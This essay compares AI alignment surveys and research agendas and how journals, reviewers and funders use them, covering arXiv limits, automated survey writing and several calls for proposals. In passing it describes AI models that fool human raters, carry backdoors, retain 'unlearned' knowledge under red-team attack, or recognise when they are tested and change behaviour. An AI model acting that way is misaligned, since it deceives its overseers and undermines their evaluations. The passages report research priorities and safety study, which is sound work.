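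The limit is two submissions a month. It applies only to the person who submits the paper, as telescoper (2026) notes, so members of a large group can take turns submitting. It will hardly affect someone with one long survey to post. But rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), so an author who isn't sure whether moderators will treat an agenda as a position paper now has to use one of the month's two submissions to find out.

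Elazar and Antoniak had warned that restricting reviews would miss most AI-generated papers, and the new limit is consistent with that warning. The new limit doesn't prove that the 2025 rule failed, because submissions might have grown even faster without it. Outsiders can't check, because arXiv doesn't publish data on the papers it rejects, and Elazar and Antoniak couldn't get the data when they asked.

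Avasthi objects that the time volunteers can spare now determines how much science becomes public. Surveys need volunteers' time at two stages, first from peer reviewers and then from moderators.

### Which outlets take long overviews?

Journals may publish either kind. *ACM Computing Surveys* published Ji and colleagues' survey, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepted the roughly hundred-page agenda by Anwar and colleagues in September 2024.

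Submissions to TMLR have roughly tripled, from 500 every 60 days or so to 500 every 19 days, according to Jessica (2026) in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. She adds that as reviewing gets noisier, authors have more reason to submit sloppy papers, because they might get lucky. arXiv introduced its rule, which relies on journals and conferences to filter surveys, when they were struggling to keep up.

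Conferences offer special tracks for surveys and new ideas, but the papers have to be short. Wang and colleagues' survey appeared in a survey track at IJCAI. AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, has a "Blue Sky Ideas" track, which in 2026 included an eight-page proposal for a new way to train reward models. In eight pages, Anwar and colleagues' 18 challenges would get less than half a page each.

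Reviewers need different criteria for surveys and agendas. Under the 2023 proposal for position papers, such papers could be opinionated but should be carefully reasoned, supported by appropriate citations and accessible to researchers in the field. An agenda could meet these criteria while leaving out most of the literature, but that omission should concern a reviewer of a survey.

The two sets of criteria may be getting closer. Nazarovets and Suchikova (2026) argue in *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* that journals increasingly want reviews that clarify concepts, resolve tensions or open new directions, and are less interested in exhaustive maps of past work. Their evidence comes from management, information systems and publishing research, so the trend may not hold for machine learning, though it matches arXiv's complaint about annotated bibliographies.

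The preprint server aiXiv is at the other extreme. It accepts papers written by AI and uses AI to review them, which takes minutes. Nazarovets and Suchikova expect it to suit descriptive reviews better than reviews that try to set a direction for a field. Authors could presumably post an alignment survey there, but they would still have to persuade people to read it.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that several studies have found most papers change little in peer review, but he added that inserting the word "no" is a tiny change with a large effect. An attentive reviewer can catch errors like the missing "not" in Casper and colleagues' preprint.

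### Do peer reviewers use overviews to judge other papers?

There seems to be no published study of whether reviewers of alignment papers use surveys or agendas to judge novelty, coverage or importance. The claims below are inferences from what the surveys and agendas contain.

A survey could help a reviewer judge novelty. Suppose a submitted paper proposes a preference-learning method that scores each sentence of an answer separately for several attributes. A reviewer who had read the description of Fine-Grained RLHF in Song's survey would know the idea wasn't new, but one who had checked only the survey's summary table wouldn't.

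Surveys can also make different methods look the same. DPO and IPO look identical in that table, for example, so a reviewer might dismiss a useful variation as a copy. A survey is therefore better for finding papers to compare with a submission than for deciding whether the submission is new.

An agenda is more useful for judging a paper's importance. An author could cite one of Anwar and colleagues' 214 questions to show that other researchers want an answer. This is reasonable evidence of interest, but with that many questions, almost any project on language model safety could fit one, so a reviewer should still ask what would change if the paper were right. It would also be unfair to mark a paper down because its problem isn't on an agenda, particularly when the agenda deliberately excludes speculative risks and agent foundations.

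Editors could easily find out more by asking on the review form which overviews, if any, the reviewer consulted. Searching published reviews for the titles of well-known surveys would be even easier, but it would miss reviewers who used a survey without mentioning it.

### What authors cite overviews for

Authors cite an overview for at least four reasons: to define a term, to give general background, to borrow a taxonomy, and to justify their choice of problem. The examples here were easy to classify and aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each reason is.

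The AAMAS proposal for training reward models contains all four. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want developers to learn a reward model from examples of expert behaviour, separately from the system it will later train. People could then inspect the reward model, correct it and use it again with another system. They cite Ji and colleagues' survey at least five times:

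| What the citation supports | Purpose |
|---|---|
| An explanation of forward and backward alignment | Definition |
| A claim that current methods make separate checks necessary | Reason for choosing the problem |
| A claim that the proposal satisfies the four RICE objectives | Borrowed taxonomy |
| A remark that a modular reward model is easier to interpret | General background |
| A mention of AI agents that learn from and work with experts | General background |

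Malomgré and Simoens use the RICE categories from Ji and colleagues' survey as a checklist. They write that their reward model provides robustness and interpretability, and that their process for auditing and repairing it provides controllability and ethicality. These are expectations about a design that they illustrate in a toy world. The categories give them properties to discuss, but no way to test for those properties.

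Malomgré and Simoens also change what they borrow from the survey. They describe backward alignment as ensuring safety through governance, although Ji and colleagues include assurance as well. They criticise it for inspecting a system without correcting it, whereas in the survey developers use their test results to revise the requirements for the next round of training. Malomgré and Simoens could reply that they want to avoid the expense of another round, since their approach would let people repair the reward model directly. Still, someone who knew the survey only through this paper wouldn't know that forward and backward alignment form a cycle.

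Citations for general background often give much less detail than this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) cites six references together for a sentence about "substantial progress" in alignment and evaluation. Its discussion of related work describes only one of the six individually, a taxonomy of evaluation techniques.

Agendas are a more natural source of problems than surveys. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* takes its whole subject from the 2016 agenda. Surveys also draw on agendas for problems. In their survey, Ji and colleagues cite Anwar and colleagues' agenda when they argue for better assurance tools.

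Citation counts give equal weight to all of these uses. Malomgré and Simoens use the survey five times, but this would add only one to its total, the same as a single mention in a group of six references. Counts also tend to favour surveys. Nazarovets and Suchikova note that reviews are over-represented among highly cited papers, which they attribute to the way reviews structure a field and save readers from searching. An alignment survey with twice as many citations as an agenda has therefore not necessarily led twice as many people to start a project.

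A citation also doesn't prove that the citing author read the document. Ji and colleagues introduce both RICE and the distinction between forward and backward alignment in their abstract, so an author could use either without opening the survey. Malomgré and Simoens' more specific citations suggest that they read beyond the abstract. Even Nazarovets and Suchikova, who study reviews professionally, make a mistake about a source. They open their article by dating arXiv's rule to late 2024, a year too early, while citing a news report from 2025.

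### How an AI system writes a survey

arXiv blamed language models for the flood of surveys, and researchers are also building systems specifically to write them. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow*, describe one called IterSurvey. Earlier systems collected all the papers at the start and fixed an outline before writing. IterSurvey reads in stages and revises its outline as it goes, which is closer to how a person would do it:

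1. Search. A language model turns the topic into several search queries. For each one, the system retrieves papers from a database of 680,000 and adds some of the most relevant works that they cite.
2. Summarise. The model reduces each paper to a "card" with its contributions, methods and findings.
3. Outline. The model reads the cards in small batches and proposes a revised outline after each batch. The system accepts the revision only if it is similar enough to the previous outline.
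4. Search again. When the cards run out, the model looks at the outline and its past queries and proposes new ones. It stops when it judges the outline complete, provided it has consulted enough papers, or when it reaches an upper limit. In the experiments it consulted 1,000–1,200 papers.
5. Prepare to write. The model reorganises the outline, adds standard parts such as an introduction and "Future Directions", and links each paper to the sections where it belongs.
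6. Draft. It writes each subsection from the linked cards and up to 60 further papers, with instructions to cite them.
7. Revise. One copy of the model reads the whole draft and criticises a section at a time, and another makes the changes. They go through the survey twice. The system also makes figures and tables and checks that they are readable.

The similarity check in step 3 keeps the outline stable, but it could also preserve a mistake. Suppose the system had organized interpretability research around superposition, and the next batch included Cammarata's argument that most neurons were understandable all along. An outline revised to reflect that argument might differ too much from the old one to pass the check. A human author could decide whether one essay justified starting again.

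Step 5 is relevant to arXiv's complaint because the template includes a "Future Directions" section, so a machine-written survey can appear to discuss open issues even if the discussion is shallow. Moderators would have to read the section to judge its depth, which a filter that checks only titles and abstracts can't do.

#### What the evaluation found

Zhang and colleagues compared IterSurvey with other survey-writing systems on 20 topics. Three language models scored the surveys for coverage, structure and relevance. A separate test measured whether the cited passages fully supported each statement and whether any citations were irrelevant. IterSurvey did better overall than the other systems, by statistically significant margins, and human experts also preferred its surveys.

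These results don't show that the system writes as well as a person. Zhang and colleagues say that such scores don't reliably measure the gap between machine-written and human-written surveys, so they built a second test, Survey-Arena, which ranks both together by comparing them in pairs. However, the system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model chosen partly for its low cost, so we can infer little from its weaknesses about what the best models can do now.

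The citation test also misses an important kind of error, the omission of relevant work. Ji and colleagues' statement about detecting deception would probably pass because the paper they cite supports it, even though they left out later criticism. A general score for coverage won't reveal the omission either, unless the judge already knows about the missing papers.

### Does this hurt catalogues more than agendas?

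Nazarovets and Suchikova distinguish descriptive reviews, which summarise what exists, from reflexive ones, which interpret a field and set its direction. They rate descriptive reviews as easy for AI to replace and reflexive ones as hard, because searching, screening and summarising are easier to automate than judgement. They also argue that once descriptive reviews are easy to produce and abundant, reviews become worse at directing researchers' attention and conveying judgement.

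Their ratings are an argument rather than a measurement. They rely partly on comparisons from 2024, which found that AI-written reviews could seem coherent and comprehensive but were weak on interpretation, and models have improved a great deal since. A language model can also write 200 open problems at least as quickly as it can summarise 200 papers, so agendas are no harder to imitate than surveys.

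Readers can check a machine-written catalogue more easily than a machine-written agenda. If they doubt the catalogue, they can open the papers it cites to see whether the descriptions are right, and search again for omissions. With an agenda, they can check that a problem is still open as far as anyone knows, but it may take years of work to learn whether it was worth choosing. Until then, they have to judge the reasons given for each problem and the record of whoever selected it. Good human authors have some advantage here, as long as readers have better grounds to trust their judgement than a model's.

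Surveys that mainly list methods will probably lose value as such lists become easier to produce. A student who wants to know how DPO differs from IPO can already ask a language model for an explanation that includes papers published since the latest survey. Surveys that add something to the literature should hold up better. For example, Pan and colleagues compared how often different methods lead to refusals of harmless questions, which required running an experiment as well as summarising existing papers.

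A widely read survey also gives researchers a shared vocabulary. Malomgré and Simoens could refer to RICE and expect some readers to recognise it. If researchers each generated a private survey with its own categories, they would have to explain their terms in every paper.

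## Which kind do funders use?

Large funders of alignment research mostly write their own agendas. When they cite other people's work, they usually cite single experiments, and they cite surveys mainly for background. This evidence comes from their public documents, which show what they wanted to pay for but not everything their staff had read. Small donors had different needs, and for six years a forum author wrote a survey for them.

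### A literature review for donors

From 2016 to 2021, Larks published a yearly review of AI safety organisations to help people decide where to donate, a job Larks compared to a securities analyst's. For each organisation, Larks summarised and judged the past year's papers, then compared them with the budget to estimate roughly how much good research a donation had bought. Larks also compared savings with the budget to show how urgently the organisation needed more money. In 2021, for example, the research group GovAI had about $3.5 million, expected it to last two or three years, and wasn't actively asking for donations.

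The comparison wasn't always possible. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute couldn't share its finances in 2021 because the university had banned it from fundraising. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published so much that Larks could cover only a sample, which made its output look smaller than it was. An average also shows what past money bought, and the next $10,000 might achieve much more or much less.

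Larks also reviewed agendas with donors in mind. Larks judged that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would help mainstream researchers enter the field but contained little that was new to the review's readers. This is a sensible way for a donor to judge an agenda, because one that repeats familiar problems can still be worth funding if it brings people into the field.

Larks stopped in 2022, citing lack of time, a growing number of conflicts of interest, and the arrival of large funders such as Open Philanthropy and FTX. Larks argued that a small donor now had three options:

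- Support a large organisation that the big funders also support. They would probably give correspondingly less, so it hardly matters which one the donor picks.
- Support a large organisation that the big funders have rejected. In that case the donor is quite likely to be wrong.
- Support a small organisation that the big funders haven't heard of. Larks probably couldn't help with that either.

A commenter replied that the reviews could now do the most good by changing the big funders' minds. Larks's argument also relies heavily on those funders judging well and continuing to fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that it may not be able to recognise a good proposal in some research areas.

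Larks later said it had never been clear how many people the reviews helped. Some donors reported benefiting from them, sometimes years later, but generally didn't say how much. These reports are weak evidence that donors used the reviews, though more direct than a citation.

### Four calls for proposals

A call for proposals is a funder's public statement of the research it wants to pay for. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, set out 21 research areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). The same year, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. Schmidt Sciences (2026), another philanthropic funder, invited proposals on trustworthy AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF)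 and DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called AI Forge in 2026.

| Call | Organised by | Overviews it refers to | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | A mixture of methods and problems | A review of reward hacking and, probably, the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues | About $40 million in total; typically $50,000 to $5 million per grant |
| The Alignment Project, 2025 | Academic discipline, then problem | Lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research | Over £27 million awarded; £50,000 to £1 million per grant |
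| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Problem | Casper and colleagues, Google DeepMind's account of its approach, and an agenda on cooperation | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, per project; no total stated |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Research field, then problem | Its own report on 15 challenges | No sum stated |

#### Open Philanthropy

Some of the 21 areas are methods, such as activation monitoring, which uses a model's internal activity to catch it misbehaving. Others are problems, such as models that learn to fool the people who rate their answers. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three.

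A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers each area in turn. Most entries explain why the work matters, set conditions for funding and suggest projects. Favaloro, who presented the guide on the Alignment Forum, described it as an "opinionated overview of recent work and open problems" with links to hundreds of papers and posts and about a hundred example projects. This makes it both a survey and an agenda. Favaloro hoped that people new to alignment research would use it too.

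The guide's entry on unlearning, or making a model forget something, is much more precise than a typical agenda question. Open Philanthropy recommends a particular test, taken from a paper by Deeb and Roger:

1. Researchers apply a method that is supposed to make a model forget a set of facts.
2. A red team gets full access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a list of some of the facts. It may use any means to bring the knowledge back, including retraining the model on the listed facts.
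3. The researchers then ask about the facts that weren't on the list. If the model can answer, those facts must still have been in the weights.

The third step works as long as nobody can infer the unlisted facts from the listed ones. The test gives applicants a starting point and a clear sign of success. Open Philanthropy writes that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information, which fits Shone and Dunlap's later results.

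Anyone proposing to use interpretability for a practical task, such as steering a model's behaviour, has to compare it with the best method that doesn't look inside the model. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a study that tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting features found with a sparse autoencoder. The adjustments worked no better than careful prompting. A survey that left out this comparison could still describe the technique accurately, but it wouldn't do much to help a funder decide whether to pay for more of it.

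The three areas with a high bar are more transparent architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Open Philanthropy says the first two have "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability". It adds that it may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals in these areas from misguided ones. Researchers can list a problem in an agenda without knowing how to judge attempts at solving it, but a funder has to choose between the attempts. An important problem may therefore go unfunded because nobody on the funder's staff can assess the applications.

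Open Philanthropy's high bar for proposals on transparent architectures looks a little less justified since Cammarata's success with a retrained image model, though the funder wanted proposals that would produce a working language model.

#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is for people from many fields, so UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. A specialist can go straight to the relevant section without learning how alignment researchers divide up their subject. Each question serves one of two aims: preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try to do them.

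The fund started with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects by the end of its first round, or very roughly £450,000 each. The institute doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026 but plans other academic grants.

UK AISI's *Interpretability* section labels most of its questions as either "established subproblems" or "new questions where we are not aware of prior work". It lists ten established questions and seven new ones. On lie detection, one established question is whether methods that work on weaker models also work on more capable ones, and one new question is whether several detectors together do better than one. "Not aware" is an honest way to claim a gap, and applicants can use the label to see which questions need a more thorough literature search before they start.

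The Alignment Project's organisers say they deliberately chose areas the AI safety community underrates. They also say they gave more detail on areas their own teams and collaborators have worked on, which is why many of the questions concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight. UK AISI's alignment team has its own research agenda, in which the institute discusses the theory of debate and says it aims to fund such research as well as conduct it.

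The yearly landscape review partly supports the claim about underrated areas, since it had few entries on debate but a great many on interpretability. Some questions within interpretability may still be neglected.

#### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences published its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), separately from its call. The agenda has three aims: to understand and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new situations, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with one another. It lists broad questions under each aim, such as what it means, for practical decisions, to call an AI system misaligned, and how to measure the degree of misalignment.

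A student would struggle to start on that question as written. Schmidt Sciences leaves it to applicants to make the questions usable. It lists fit with the agenda among its selection criteria, but proposals don't have to match any question word for word, and it warns against covering many questions superficially. Common reasons for rejection include vague methods, no account of what could be learned if the project failed, and new benchmarks without a good argument that they measure what they are supposed to. Open Philanthropy's guide does more to make its questions usable, which helps newcomers but may also steer applicants towards the projects its staff already had in mind.

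Schmidt Sciences also ran a smaller pilot on using interpretability to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability* (2026).

#### AI Forge

For AI Forge, representatives of frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 US defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research priorities. The resulting report lists 15 challenges in interpretability, control and robustness against attacks. NSF says companies don't concentrate on many problems important to national security because those problems have no immediate commercial use. University teams will propose projects on the challenges, and the organisers plan to revisit the list every six months. That should help keep applicants from working on problems that have already been solved, though a challenge could become outdated before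 a project lasting several years is finished.

### Did the document shape the call?

A funder's call for proposals may cite a document that didn't influence it. One way to judge influence is to ask whether the call would probably have been different without the document. This takes some guesswork because funders rarely publish their drafts.

NSF describes the AI Forge challenges report as a roadmap for the programme, and reviewers use Schmidt Sciences' agenda to select projects. Both documents are agendas, and the funders either wrote them or organised their writing.

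Some single papers also influence what funders ask for. One of Open Philanthropy's favourite research areas is estimating how often a model will do something very rare. If a model misbehaves once in a billion prompts, testing it on a million random prompts has only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Wu and Hilton had already studied whether researchers could estimate such probabilities from a model's internal activity. Open Philanthropy quotes their statement of the problem and asks for follow-up work, including better results on their benchmarks. Without their paper, this entry would very likely have been different.

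Casper and colleagues' hybrid of survey and agenda is a different case, because Schmidt Sciences cites it only to support a general point about the "known limitations" of current alignment techniques. It appears in half a sentence that would read almost the same without the citation. Schmidt Sciences also refers readers to Google DeepMind's account of its approach for an overview of oversight methods, and Open Philanthropy's guide refers them to Lilian Weng's review of reward hacking. With these references, the funders don't have to explain the background themselves, which is one use of surveys.

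Open Philanthropy's guide mentions neither Ji and colleagues' survey nor Anwar and colleagues' agenda, though the staff may have read both. Shared topics don't show whether they used either one. Krueger and Anwar had called data poisoning highly neglected, and a year later Open Philanthropy made backdoors a favourite area, partly because someone might tamper with a model. But it wanted studies in which the attacker has full control of the model's weights. A study of an attacker who can only corrupt the human ratings used in RLHF would have had low priority or been out of scope. If the agenda did influence the call for proposals, Open Philanthropy changed the problem considerably.

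#### An agenda written after the grants

Publication dates sometimes show that an agenda could not have influenced a funder's call. NSF ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and issued calls in 2023 and 2024. In February 2025 the researchers it had funded met with other specialists at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss their results. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reported on the workshop and proposed a new research agenda, which came too late to shape either call.

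The earlier grants probably influenced the agenda, because they determined who took part. Most of the funded researchers came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification) or work on systems such as robots. The organisers invited experts on machine learning theory and language models to broaden the discussion, but the agenda still leans strongly towards engineering. Its questions include how to define safety requirements that depend on context but that a computer can still analyse, and how to certify that a system meets them. For example, a robot spilling water can be harmless in a laboratory but dangerous in the home of somebody who needs care.

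Alur and colleagues use surveys in the usual way, citing three for readers who want to know more about existing techniques for analysing safety. They also argue that AI companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, so governments should fund academic research on it. The argument is reasonable, but many of the people making it would benefit from such funding. At least six NSF staff took part in the workshop, so the ideas could easily have reached the agency. NSF's announcement of AI Forge doesn't mention the workshop.

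### How funders say they choose

The funders describe their choices briefly, and their accounts differ:

- Open Philanthropy drew up its list with technical advisors. It says the list is biased towards areas its evaluators know, and isn't meant to contain the objectively most important ones. The areas are supposed to address two worries: AI agents at nearly human level, and later systems far beyond it.
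- UK AISI looked for areas that it thinks others underrate.
- Schmidt Sciences took advice from experts in universities, companies and nonprofits.
- NSF and DARPA brought companies and government agencies together to reach a consensus.

None of these accounts mentions a questionnaire in which experts ranked research areas. A questionnaire can record disagreement. If half of the experts give an area 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 1, its average is 5, the same as an area that everyone rates 5. A funder willing to take risks might prefer the disputed area, but a group trying to reach consensus would probably leave it out. Publishing the scores would also let applicants see how far the final list reflected the experts' views rather than the staff's.

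### A matched pair for governments

Governments have a survey and an agenda on much the same subject. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews evidence about the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. The Singapore Consensus sets out what researchers should work on next. It covers only technical research, so it doesn't advise governments on which laws to pass.

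A planning committee drafted the agenda in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) from the research proposals in the Report and about a dozen other lists of priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries then commented, in writing and at a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised the draft several times. They also adopted the Report's idea of "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection in case one fails.

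Song and colleagues also name "Anwar" and "Ji" among their sources, most likely meaning the agenda and the survey. If so, both kinds of overview helped shape a document that governments and funders read, though the calls for proposals mention neither. But each was only one source among many, and it is hard to trace a particular priority to either.

The 2026 edition shows more clearly how evidence becomes a priority. The International AI Safety Report had described AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite this and list possible remedies for researchers to pursue, such as removing clues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour during it. Funders can learn about the problem from the Report, but the Consensus also gives them specific research to request.

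#### What changed between the editions

The 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Research on making society more resilient was part of the third. Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention isn't enough. They also gave more attention to models whose weights anyone can download, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Once a developer releases such a model, nobody can recall it, and its safeguards are fairly easy to remove. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs.

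The new edition is also more useful to funders. Song and colleagues wanted to encourage conversations between scientists and policymakers, and argued for more investment in general terms. Bengio and colleagues say they hope to inform research funding, and sort their priorities into seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and mental health. So a health ministry can find the questions about chatbots and vulnerable users without reading the technical chapters.

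Bengio and colleagues write that the science of child safety is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and adoption. They add that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. A research grant may therefore do less good there than a rule requiring companies to use the tools they already have. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar distinction by recording why each problem in their agenda is still open.

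#### Did either edition affect funding?

The Consensus states a hope of informing funding, which is much weaker evidence of influence than a call for proposals that named the Consensus as its reason for including a topic. The timing of two calls also limits how much the Consensus could have influenced them. Open Philanthropy's main deadline was 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first Singapore meeting. Schmidt Sciences accepted proposals until 17 May 2026, the day before the second meeting began.

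Schmidt Sciences could have used the 2025 edition, but influence may also have run in the other direction. Contributors to that edition include staff from Schmidt Sciences, UK AISI and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another backer of the Alignment Project. The edition also drew on UK AISI's own research priorities. If a later call from one of these funders matches the Consensus, the funder may be repeating priorities it helped to write.

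## How does each kind affect how mature the field looks?

A respectable argument from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn suggests that agendas may make alignment look more mature than surveys do. This is nearly the opposite of what would seem natural, since a survey catalogues methods and an agenda lists unsolved problems.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that researchers in a mature science share a set of model achievements, from which they learn which problems are worth working on and what a solution should look like. They spend most of their time on "normal science", which Kuhn compared to solving puzzles. In a young field, rival schools still argue about what the problems are. If Kuhn is right, an agreed list of well-posed problems is a sign of maturity, because a field that disagreed about its questions couldn't produce one.

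An open problem is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense only if researchers are confident that it has a solution and have rules for recognising one. Kuhn doubted that a cure for cancer or a lasting peace would qualify, important as they are. The question in Anwar and colleagues' agenda about how to account for changes in values over time doesn't qualify. The Atari experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 does, because they specified both the baseline and the ideal result.

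If the common-sense view is right, readers of any agenda should rate alignment as less mature than readers of a survey do, and a longer list of problems should make the field look even less mature. Kuhn was writing about the sciences themselves, not readers' impressions of them, but if his account also applies to those impressions, the quality of a list should matter more than its length. Precise problems that many researchers accept should make the field look more mature, and vague or disputed ones should make it look less mature.

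Both views could be partly right, because a field can agree on its questions long before it agrees on results. It isn't clear that alignment researchers agree even on their questions. The agendas published between 2016 and 2026 overlap a good deal, but none is just an update of another. How precisely a field states its problems is also a poor guide to its age. The typical problem in the 2016 list is more like a puzzle than the typical question in the 2024 list, even though the field was eight years older by then.

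### What a review does to the papers it cites

The best evidence on how reviews affect a field comes from outside alignment. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) analysed 5.9 million articles from 1,155 journals, published between 1990 and 2016. It defines a review as an article in one of the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to sum up a subject. This definition misses many other reviews but rarely includes articles that aren't reviews.

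They built a model of how many citations an article gets each year, allowing for its age, length, discipline and journal, among other things. They also allowed for how often later papers cite an article alongside work that reviews cover, since reviewers may favour articles that were about to rise or fall anyway. Simplified, the part of the model about reviews is

log(expected citations) = other factors + β log₂(1 + number of reviews so far).

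The first review changes the last term from 0 to β, which multiplies expected citations in every later year by e^β. The average β is −0.119, which gives a multiplier of 0.89, or 11% fewer citations. But among articles that a review did cite, the median multiplier is 0.617, or nearly 40% fewer citations.

These figures differ because they describe different sets of articles. The model gives every article its own β, including the more than 90% that no Annual Reviews article cited. Those articles provide no information about a review's effect, and McMahan and McFarland explain that they may pull the average towards zero. The figure of nearly 40% covers only the articles that a review cited. A simpler version of the model, in which β varies only between journals, gives an average of about −0.40, or a loss of about a third, which also suggests that 11% is too low for an article that a review has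 cited.

Later authors typically cite the review instead of the articles it mentions. But about 30% of the reviewed articles are cited at least slightly more, and about 12% of those more than double their citations.

To find out which articles benefit, McMahan and McFarland mapped the reference list of each review, linking two articles whenever a later paper cited both. Before the review, the map tends to have several tight clusters with a few links between them. In the seven years after the review, the clusters loosen and most articles become connected through a handful of hubs. Articles that were already prominent and bridged separate clusters are the most likely to become hubs. For example, before a 1997 review of climate models that include economics and politics, papers on atmospheric modelling formed a dense cluster. Afterwards, authors cited those papers together less often and cited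 them more often with the new hubs.

McMahan and McFarland argue that surveys help turn a messy area of research into a recognised specialty. The area gets a simpler story, and the arguments within each cluster of work get less attention. The same could plausibly happen in alignment. For example, someone who cites Ji and colleagues' survey on detecting deception, without reading the paper behind the claim, is less likely to find later criticism that the survey leaves out.

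An alignment preprint probably doesn't have effects as large as these, though. To measure the changes in the maps, McMahan and McFarland compared about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere, many of which were also reviews. So they measured what an invited review in a prestigious series adds to the effect of an ordinary one, and even that was small. Clustering, for example, fell by an extra 7% of a standard deviation. An uninvited survey on a preprint server is more like the articles in the comparison group.

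Reviews this prestigious are also scarce. The study covers about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles over 27 years, whereas arXiv complained of receiving hundreds of computer science surveys a month. The citation data stop in 2016 and leave out conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. McMahan and McFarland counted citations, which are at best an indirect sign of what readers believe. They didn't study agendas, though one with a long bibliography, like Anwar and colleagues', might draw citations away from the papers it discusses in much the same way.

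### The wording of the headings

Anwar and colleagues offer advice on how to skim their hundred-page agenda. Someone who skims will rely heavily on the headings, which differ greatly between the survey and the agenda. The table compares the survey's four main chapters (excluding the introduction and conclusion) with the agenda's 18 challenges.

| What the heading does | Ji and colleagues, 4 chapters | Anwar and colleagues, 18 challenges |
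|---|---|---|
| Names a method or an area of work | 4 | 0 |
| States a lack of knowledge, tools or assurance | 0 | 11 |
| States a flaw, risk or harm | 0 | 7 |

The survey's "Governance" heading corresponds to "LLM Governance Is Lacking" in the agenda, and "Safety Evaluations", a section in the survey's assurance chapter, corresponds to "LLM Evaluations Are Confounded and Biased". Six of the eleven gaps named in the agenda are gaps in understanding, such as "Effects of Scale on Capabilities Are Not Well-Characterized".

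Sorting the headings takes some judgement, since biased evaluations could count as a lack of good ones. The result also depends on the level of heading. Two of the agenda's three group headings, "Scientific Understanding of LLMs" and "Development and Deployment Methods", are as neutral as the chapter headings in Ji and colleagues' survey. The survey has some negative headings at lower levels, including the one about superposition, which is now out of date.

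The grammar of the headings also matters. All 18 challenge headings are complete sentences that can be true or false, while the survey's chapter headings only name topics. "Governance" would be an accurate heading whether AI governance was excellent or terrible, so it doesn't imply that anything works. But it also doesn't indicate that problems remain, which is why a reader might get the impression that the field is settled.

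An agenda's claims can go out of date, however. One of the 18 headings is "Tools for Interpreting or Explaining LLM Behavior Are Absent or Lack Faithfulness". That was a fair summary in 2024, but it is too sweeping after the recent work on describing neurons. A newcomer who reads the agenda in 2026 could therefore underestimate how much progress the field has made.

Some of the survey's wording could mislead in the other direction. In the caption to their diagram of the alignment cycle, Ji and colleagues write that the cycle is repeated "until reaching a sufficient level of alignment", which makes success sound like a matter of repeating it enough times. They are more careful in the main text, and they don't argue that the cycle must eventually succeed.

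#### Does "trade-off" imply that safety is for sale?

An agenda can also imply that researchers know more than they do. When Krueger and Anwar announced theirs on the Alignment Forum, a reader objected to the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs". The reader preferred it to the older term "alignment tax" but thought many people would still take it to mean that developers know how to make a system safe if they are willing to give up some performance. The reader was worried more about people in governance, most of whom will never read the papers that contain the caveats, than about current language models.

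The phrase could mislead. Suppose a developer can cut the risk of a disaster from 20% to 10% by making a model somewhat less capable, and to 6% by making it much less capable, but no useful version gets below 5%. The developer faces a trade-off at every step but still can't make a useful model safe. The reader suggested describing the trade-off as one between performance and a lower bound on risk, but admitted that this wasn't very catchy.

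Krueger and Anwar seem to agree on the substance. They write that nobody has a way to provide high levels of assurance for the most advanced systems, and that this is likely to last. The full heading, "Safety-Performance Trade-offs Are Poorly Understood", is one of the agenda's eleven negative headings. But counting negative headings misses the assumptions behind this one, since a reader who accepts it has accepted that the trade-offs exist, and perhaps that sacrificing enough performance would make a system safe.

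### Problem lists can mislead too

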